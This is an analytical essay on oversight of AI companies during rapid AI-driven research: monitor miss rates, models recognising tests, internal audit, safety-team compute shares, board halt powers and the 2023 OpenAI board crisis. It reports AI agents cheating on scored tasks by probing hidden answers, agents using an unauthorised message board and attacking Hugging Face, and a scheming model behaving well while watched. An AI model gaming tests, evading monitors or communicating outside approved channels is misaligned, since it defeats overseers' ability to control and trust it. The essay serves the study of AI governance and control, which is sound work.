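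About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 of their logs, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If those 50 were a random sample and all were harmless, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the flagged logs were harmful, which could still mean nearly 6,000. Anthropic presumably reads the most suspicious logs first, so it is more likely to catch the worst cases but learns less about the rest.

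Sorting actions by risk reduces the review load, but the number of reviewers needed depends heavily on which actions require human sign-off. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, or six million in total. If one action in 10,000 needs sign-off and each review takes 15 minutes, the company needs about 19 full-time reviewers. At one in 1,000, it needs nearly 190. A large laboratory could easily assign 19 people to this work but would resist assigning 190, particularly since the people best qualified to review research are the ones it wants doing research.

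Practice does not seem to solve the problem either. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* reports that the human effort of approving changes did not decline by itself as the system improved, and advises anyone running such a loop to monitor that effort. The paper covers one software project, not a frontier laboratory, but there is no obvious reason why approval would take less effort in a laboratory.

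Money is not the main constraint on human review. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. A company spending on this scale could put a few percent of that amount into human review. It could also let the number of reviewers limit the number of agents. If the queue for sign-off grows beyond a day, the gateway stops accepting new projects until reviewers catch up. This is unpopular because it works by slowing research. Without such a limit, reviewers under pressure approve things they haven't read.

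The usual answer is to have AI do more of the checking. When AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor another model, it missed 19% of the known violations, according to ai-monitor. Contrary to what most people would expect, it missed 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. Perhaps a plausible explanation makes a bad action look better to the monitor, as it often does to human reviewers. A company should test its monitors both with and without the reasoning before it decides what to show them.

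How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 19% of violations, both will miss only 3.6% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 19% when their mistakes are the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that using a different verifier does not ensure independence, because evaluators may share systematic blind spots. Models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text, so the figure for the Centre's two monitors would probably be in between. A company could measure it by planting known violations and counting how many get past both.

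### When models suspect a test

The other main weakness is in the tests before first use. They are informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it would at work, and models have become good at telling the two apart. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs in AISI's evaluations, although the testers had tried to hide this.

Tests can become much less likely to catch misbehavior when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it never suspected one, 200 test runs would almost certainly catch it. If it suspects a test 85% of the time, only 30 of the 200 runs could reveal misbehavior, and there is about a one in five chance that none of them does. At 95%, only ten runs could reveal it, and the model would pass about three times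 in five.

This is the worst case. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, or it may have the same suspicion during real work, in which case the test is still a fair guide. The company needs to know how often the model has this suspicion in each setting and whether its behaviour changes when it does. The company is well placed to find out because it has the logs of real internal use, which outside testers usually lack.

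Reading a model's reasoning has been the best way to discover such suspicions, but it is becoming less dependable. New models increasingly solve complex tasks without visible intermediate steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (quoted in Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*).

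Tests are still worth running, because the company learns something important if a model misbehaves even when it suspects that somebody is watching. A pass has become much weaker evidence, and a rule that gives a model full access after it passes relies on that weaker evidence.

A better rule would make access depend on a record of real work. For example, a new model might spend its first two weeks in the sandbox, doing real tasks for a few dozen staff, with no power to change shared code or launch large training runs. People would read a random sample of its logs as well as the flagged ones. The model would gain one permission at a time and lose it if the logs showed a problem. A scheming model could still behave well for two weeks, so the company should withhold some permissions however good the model's record is, above all the power to change its own monitoring.

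## What a safety team needs in order to matter

If a new model has to earn its permissions one at a time, safety researchers must develop ways to make models behave and build the monitoring to catch them when they don't. Somebody must then decide from the model's record whether it is safe enough for a particular use, and somebody should check whether the tests behind that decision were any good and whether the company followed its own rules.

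Companies often give all of this to one "safety team", although people are poor judges of their own work. A researcher who has spent a year on a monitoring system will be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. An evaluator who has already approved a model has a reason to avoid finding out that the tests were faulty.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

Most listed companies, and banks especially, separate these jobs with the three-lines model of risk management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies this model to AI. The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second gives expert help and monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which stays out of the company's main operations and tells the board whether the company's risk management works. In an AI company, the people who train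 models and build safeguards would be the first line, the evaluators who judge the models the second, and a small group of auditors the third.

A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that estimate, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. Outside directors need this second opinion because most of their information comes from executives.

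Schuett suggests that auditors ask why nobody has tested for a particular dangerous ability, sit in on discussions of test results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also use interviews and documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only formally. Employees could bring concerns to the auditors without going through a manager. An auditor might have noticed before publication that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative response, which METR pointed out afterwards.

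When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, judging by public information. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

The main drawback of an internal audit in a takeoff is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would probably have found flaws that could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. At a progress multiple of 10, six weeks brings as much progress as about 14 months did before. Management often finds informal ways to influence auditors, and in a takeoff it would also press them to hurry. Few people know both AI and auditing, and audit methods would quickly go out of date.

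Most of the auditing should therefore happen before the takeoff. Auditors can check in advance how the company calculates its progress multiple, whether its monitors can freeze a run, and who can edit the logs. Once research speeds up, they could attend decisions as they happen and answer a few narrow questions the board has already chosen, such as whether the required tests ran on the model version now in use. Auditors can answer a question like that in a day, but a full review takes longer.

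### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to that, according to about six people familiar with its work. It had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

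Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team the 1–2% that the New Yorker reported and still been on schedule.

The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every seven months, 20% of what it had in July 2023 would be 1.25% of what it had 28 months later, and giving the team that much would still have kept the promise.

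The team also needed influence within the company. Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and stepped down from the board when Altman returned. Most of the sources said the chip shortage then got worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. One said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

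### What to settle beforehand

A company can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on four things while it still has time to argue about them:

1. **Power to delay.** The head of evaluation should be able to keep a model out of internal use for a fixed time, say 72 hours, without anyone's approval. Managers will find a short, limited power easier to grant than a veto. Anyone who overrules the delay should have to give the board a written reason.
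2. **A share of computing power.** The company should define it as a percentage of all the chips it currently uses for research, measure it every week, and give the auditors the figures, including any requests it refused. The share matters more as AI takes over research, because chips then supply the researchers as well as their experiments. A team with 2% of the chips will have roughly 2% of the company's AI researchers, however many people it employs.
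3. **Access to the strongest internal models.** Safety staff should get each model on the same day as the other research teams, along with its logs and written reasoning. If they get it a month later and the progress multiple is 10, they will be working with tools that are ten months behind by the old standard.
4. **A route past management.** Evaluators and auditors should be able to reach a named director the same day, and managers should not be able to dismiss or reassign them for doing so.

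A small company might start by giving its safety team a way to take concerns past management, which costs almost nothing. The team's share of computing power is the most expensive thing it needs, and probably the first that managers will try to take back when a rival gets close.

### Where the teams sit in 2026

In July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive whose new title is VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

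In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) originally accepted this account, but was later updated to report OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said it had separate leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. Constantin concluded that no single team could see all the risks together any more, though on OpenAI's account Jain presumably can.

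A reasonable argument for putting safety and research together is that safety staff who work near the researchers hear about a new model earlier. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop". This arrangement suits people who build safeguards, but it is worse for those who judge whether a model is safe enough, because their boss's boss is also responsible for getting the research done.

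Besides its Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic has had a stress-testing team with an explicit mandate to show how its alignment strategy could fail. Schuett mentions this team as a model for auditors. Such a team checks the people who judge safety, but it covers the science more than the management. Outside reviewers such as METR cover some of the rest. When Schuett wrote, Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council that was mostly concerned with the company's ethics principles, and Schuett found no team there or at its rivals that managed risk as a whole.

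According to *Lab Safety Culture*, the nonprofit SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak" in 2025. In another outside assessment that winter, no company scored above C+ overall, and all of them got a D or an F for existential safety. These grades are about a year old, and they are little evidence of whether a safety team could delay a model now.

### Letting AI do the safety work

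No company could hire and train safety researchers fast enough to keep up with a takeoff that lasted a few months. The hope is that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Some of the best evidence for this is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on a safety problem.

The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, was one that the Superalignment team had worked on in 2023, and Leike is among the authors of the new study. A weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, much as humans might one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score is:

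share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes, shared their findings on a forum, and sent their results to a remote server for scoring. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour.

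The researchers gave each agent a different vague hint, because without the hints the agents all settled on similar ideas and made less progress. The agents did much worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, which poses a small problem for anyone who wants AI research to go through a series of approvals.

The best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, twice the human result. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise.

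Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it as one of the agents' top ideas, and it had recovered only 0.78 of the gap. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against the method that recovered 0.97. It is still a reason not to assume that a fix found on small models will work on the models a company uses.

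The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. They disqualified the entries they detected.

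In a follow-up, Anthropic gave its agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

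In the result more relevant to a takeoff, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Within 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. The released version had closed 72%. A company that has to align a new generation every few weeks would need something like this to work. However, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and it measured only failures that existing benchmarks cover.

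### Who checks the work

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had fairly elaborate checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required each agent to write a short paper about its method before it saw any results, so that it could not invent an explanation afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any paper that did not match its code. The final tests used data that the agents could not access.

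A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever the agents failed to recognise as cheating.

People could not have read all 1,600 transcripts. At half an hour each, that would have taken one person 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The agents could have produced them in two days if the ten searches had run at the same time.

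Wen and colleagues can still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if companies reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to produce work that humans can follow. They also think the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing the tests.

Those tests work best for problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues cite the argument that automating research is more dangerous where humans have to judge the answer, because errors get through when their judgment is flawed. Humans would have to judge whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and a takeoff would make that question urgent.

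A company could therefore hand most safety research to AI, but it should be slower to hand over the judging of safeguards, and slowest to hand over the audit of those judgments. Its human staff would spend their time choosing what to measure and spot-checking the AI's work and the monitors. If the same AI designed a safeguard, judged it and audited the judgment, it would be checking its own work, which the three lines are meant to prevent.

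### Ten people on the inside

All of this assumes that the company wants a strong safety team. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers a company that doesn't. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. His hypothetical company is in a hurry and expresses concern about AI risk but does little about it. Only ten of its employees are seriously worried about losing control of its models.

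The ten people on the safety team could gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and research how to build a model that people could trust with more of the work. They would have little influence, so it must be easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and must not slow down other teams, because the company will remove any safeguard that does.

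Shlegeris thinks ten such people could reduce the risk substantially, and that people outside the company should help them by developing safety methods that a careless company could easily adopt. More cautious companies that had fallen behind might do more good by working on safety methods for the leading company than by making their own models safer.

Several readers thought this was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, although checking logs after the fact might barely do so. The same reader guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power, because they might be 1% of the researchers and the company would value their work less than other research. Another said that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team. A company might also block publication of any evidence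 that made it look bad, or stop hiring people who worry about safety.

Once agents do the research, these percentages also determine how much labor the safety team has. If a company runs 30,000 agents, as Anthropic does, and shares them out in proportion to computing power, 0.3% is 90 agents and 3% is 900. Even the lower figure gives each of the ten people nine agents to direct, which is a useful research group. At the higher figure, each would have 90, and they could not read all the results.

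Another objection is that such a team can make a reckless project look more careful than it is, because the company can mention its safety staff to recruits, investors and officials. OpenAI advertised its 20% promise in July 2023, and the public learned only ten months later that the team had not received the chips. Even Schuett lists good publicity as a benefit of internal audit, and acknowledges that being seen to have auditors might matter more to a company than what they do.

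This objection applies more to a famous team with a large promised budget than to ten people installing monitors. If those ten left, the company would probably carry on without the monitors. But outsiders should not treat the existence of a safety team as evidence that a company is safe. They could instead ask what share of computing power the team was promised, what share it received last month, and how many times the team has delayed a model.

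In a fast takeoff, AI would do most of the work, so a company's leaders could run their most advanced project with a tiny trusted group and tell nobody else, perhaps because they fear leaks or want the power for themselves. Even a safety team of ten determined people might then spend the whole takeoff monitoring an older model. As a precaution, the company could require the same monitoring for every project that uses its research chips and give the safety team the full list of projects. The engineers who assign the chips would then be well placed to notice if a project was missing from the list.

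## What a board can do in weeks

An engineer who notices that a project is missing from the safety team's list needs to be able to tell someone above the chief executive, which in most companies means the board of directors. In September 2026 President Trump and technology executives agreed that AI companies would regulate themselves, with audits and board oversight. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

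### Four powers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business. Directors delegate nearly all of that work to managers, but they can take any of it back.

A board's best-known power is to dismiss the chief executive, which a majority of directors can usually do at a single meeting, with immediate effect. If the concern is a dangerous model, however, the model keeps running under the next chief executive unless the board also orders it shut down.

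Directors can demand information, and a Delaware court will back a director who needs the company's records to do the job. The difficulty is knowing what to ask for. Managers will respond with a presentation if a director only asks whether the research is safe, so it is more useful to request the latest progress multiple and a list of every model that can launch a training run, which an outsider can check.

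The board also approves spending, typically once a year. In a software-only takeoff the company already owns the chips, so a cash budget controls very little. A board that wants this power to matter should approve how the company divides its chips, for example by requiring the board's consent before any one project takes more than a tenth of them.

Finally, a board can forbid or require a whole class of decisions. For example, it might resolve that no model may take over research from its predecessor until a committee of directors agrees. This is probably the most useful power in a fast takeoff, because the resolution still applies between board meetings. It also prevents the chief executive from quietly rewriting the company's triggers and rules for internal use.

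A Delaware board acts by voting at a meeting or by the written consent of every director, so one dissenter can force a meeting. But the board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, and three directors on call are much easier to gather than seven.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Directors of an ordinary company can defend a safety halt as good for the business in the long run, and courts usually defer to them. This defence is easier in a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, this protects directors from angry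 investors when the board puts AI safety ahead of the share price.

The law does much less about directors who fail to halt. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Before Anthropic's listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion (carried by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). At that valuation, $2 million is about a millionth of the company, so it would be easy to find a plaintiff. But the suit would be hard to win, because an informed director with no personal stake breaches the duty only if no one of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision.

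OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries (all of humanity), obtained this commitment before letting OpenAI restructure. However, OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who audit the restructuring. Allowing a new model to launch experiments could be a safety decision or an ordinary research decision, and the classification determines whether directors may consider stockholders' financial interests.

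Directors also have to make sure they hear about dangers. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies the Caremark cases, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, to self-improving AI. Directors can be liable if they never set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or set one up and ignored its warnings. But the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The Delaware courts dismissed such a claim over the 2020 SolarWinds hack. No court has yet applied the version of this duty that covers mission-critical risks to self-improving AI.

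Any court judgment against directors would come long after a takeoff had ended, but fear of one could influence them during it. A director who has received a written warning that the research model can edit its own logs can't later deny having known. Under a 2023 case about McDonald's, executives have a similar duty to report red flags upward. Anyone who wants a board to act should therefore give it a specific warning in writing.

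### Who could order a halt at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in model development and deployment. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release.

Delaware's list of commitments does not mention halting training or internal use. The committee could argue that its general power to require safety measures covers both. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's safety-related actions, but Not For Private Gain notes that the contract is not public. If the wording is unclear, the committee and the managers could spend much of the little time they have arguing about it.

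The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data, without any pushback. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal training and evaluation after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the pause.

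OpenAI has a written rule for halting research, the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. But in May 2026 it published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, the second framework omits the duty to stop development and mostly covers models that outsiders can use. California can penalise breaches of the second framework, but probably not of the first.

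The committee's independence is also limited. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures safety. This is slightly worrying because the nonprofit's board is meant to check the company.

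### Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but two small groups still choose its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, which lets them elect the other three directors.

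Public shareholders generally cannot change the result of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They could sell their shares in protest at a halt, but they could not vote to end it. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, which is unlikely to matter in a takeoff lasting a few months.

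The chief executive or a majority of the board could halt internal work at Anthropic. The trust would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace them. Replacing them could be slow because of a rule for one of the trust's four board seats. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the change. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee.

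Without the staff's support, the trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This has some merit, since employees may know more about a model than the trustees do. But organising a staff vote during a takeoff would take time, and many of the voters would own shares.

One of the trust's board seats was also empty in late October, leaving six directors who could split evenly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force earlier that month. A trust that wants a majority in an emergency should keep its seats filled.

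Outsiders also cannot tell how secure the trust's powers are. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it. loops found no such provision in the charter and concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Bilanz reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but outsiders cannot tell which ones without seeing the agreement.

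The trustees often attend board meetings, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg, so they hear much of what directors hear. In October the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan knows an industry that tests its products for years. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would need somebody to interpret the evidence.

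### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Google's executives or Alphabet's board could halt DeepMind's internal work. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud businesses, so they have less time to oversee AI research than the board of a company that does little else.

Weinberg reports that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Meta's directors could order a halt against his wishes, but he could then replace them. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk extra votes before it listed in June.

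| Company | Who could halt internal work | Who could replace those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or company board; perhaps the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | The trust for four seats, subject to a possible staff vote on one; the founders for three |
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives or Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
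| Meta | Zuckerberg, or the board if he lets it | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | Musk, through his extra votes in SpaceX |

Meta and xAI could probably stop fastest, since one person at each company can give the order alone. They also have the weakest protection if that person does not want to stop. Regulators, courts and staff could still pressure him, but the board could not do much.

### Five days in November 2023

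The board of a leading AI company has fired its chief executive only once, when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, at their request.

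- Friday, November 17: Around noon in San Francisco, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They also removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, learned of it just before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.
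- Saturday, November 18: Staff and investors asked for a fuller explanation and did not get one. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.
- Sunday, November 19: Altman came to the office on a guest's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.
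- Monday, November 20: Employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati was among them, and so was Sutskever, who publicly regretted taking part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday, November 21: Late in the evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined a new board with D'Angelo, and the other directors left.

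Nobody seriously disputed that the board could legally fire Altman, and it needed only a video call to do so. But it could not run the company without the staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The directors had not prepared an explanation that employees would accept, and their interim chief executive soon wanted Altman back. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

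The episode is weaker evidence about a safety halt, because the board never ordered anyone to stop training a model. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, safety was at least part of why they no longer trusted him.

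Employees might accept a two-week pause with written reasons much more readily than the sudden loss of a popular chief executive. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers the company had just fired.

Automation would also reduce the staff's leverage. In 2023 the staff's threat to resign worked because OpenAI could not build models without them. If AI agents did most of the research, 700 resignations would do less damage, and control of the chips and the model weights would matter more. This could help a board, provided that the engineers who run the computing clusters would follow its orders, but it could equally help a chief executive who refused to obey the board.

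### Two boards in the same three months

Suppose a takeoff lasts 91 days, and the company's progress multiple passes a trigger on day 10. Compare two boards the company might have. The first meets quarterly, has its next meeting on day 45, and hears only from management. The second has standing authority, its own technical adviser, and a rule that a committee of directors must meet within 72 hours of any trigger.

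| Step | Quarterly board | Board with standing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Directors learn of the trigger | Day 45, from papers written about two weeks earlier | Day 10, from an automatic notice |
| Somebody independent reads the data | Nobody | Day 11, the board's adviser |
| First decision | Day 45: asks managers for a full report | Day 13: holds back the next model for two weeks |
| Decision based on a full report | Day 136, at the next meeting | Day 27 |

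The quarterly board meets once during the takeoff. It makes its first decision 35 days after the trigger, which at a progress multiple of 10 is nearly a year of progress at the old pace. It discusses the full report 45 days after the takeoff ends. The second board makes its first decision after three days, or about a month of progress at the old pace, and its second with 64 days of the takeoff left.

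Any board that meets quarterly can also call an emergency meeting. In 2023, OpenAI's directors acted without waiting for a scheduled meeting. But directors need someone to tell them there is an emergency, and managers who expect to solve the problem themselves may not tell them.

A board of directors that met every three months might not have met at all in the 65 days leading up to the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board on May 12, according to Not For Private Gain. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a patch, OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16.

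The public doesn't know what the Safety and Security Committee heard during those weeks. If staff had been required to call a director whenever agents communicated outside approved channels, the problem would have reached the board by June 27. The director might still have agreed with the staff, but could have asked what the agents were saying to each other.

The most important part of standing authority is the rule for what happens before the directors can meet. If research continues as normal, any delay helps the people who want to continue. A better default is that, once a trigger fires, the current research model keeps working but gets no new permissions, and no successor replaces it until the committee votes. Managers who want to move faster then have a good reason to produce their evidence quickly. The 72-hour hold suggested earlier for the head of evaluation would expire just as the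 committee met.

The resolution should settle several practical matters:

- Two of three named directors can act for the committee, and none of them is an executive.
- A halt ends after 14 days unless they renew it, so a busy committee can't stop research by forgetting about it.
- The engineers who assign chips have written instructions to carry out the committee's orders, even if a manager objects.
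- The board has a named interim chief executive who has agreed in advance to enforce a halt, and a draft explanation for staff and large investors.

The last of these comes from the events of 2023, when the board had neither. The third needs a drill. The committee could halt one small project on an ordinary workday and time how long the chips take to go idle.

The technical adviser should work for the board, not for management, and should start well before any takeoff. An adviser hired on day 13 would spend much of the window learning how the company's systems work. Unlike an internal auditor, the adviser interprets the current week's results, and so needs to read the logs directly and talk to the safety staff without a manager present. In October 2026, after OpenAI had fired them, Korbak and two other safety staff warned its committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak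 openly.

If the trigger fires wrongly once a month and each false alarm takes three days to clear, the company can't promote a new research model about 10% of the time. Research would slow by less than that, because other work would continue. The directors' time may be the bigger problem. Somebody who runs a drug company cannot easily be on call for an AI company too, so a board that wants a 72-hour rule should recruit at least two directors who can be on call.

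### A fictional rehearsal

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a decision in detail. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-4 to do its AI research about 50 times as fast as humans could. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, but no proof. An employee leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government then joins OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee.

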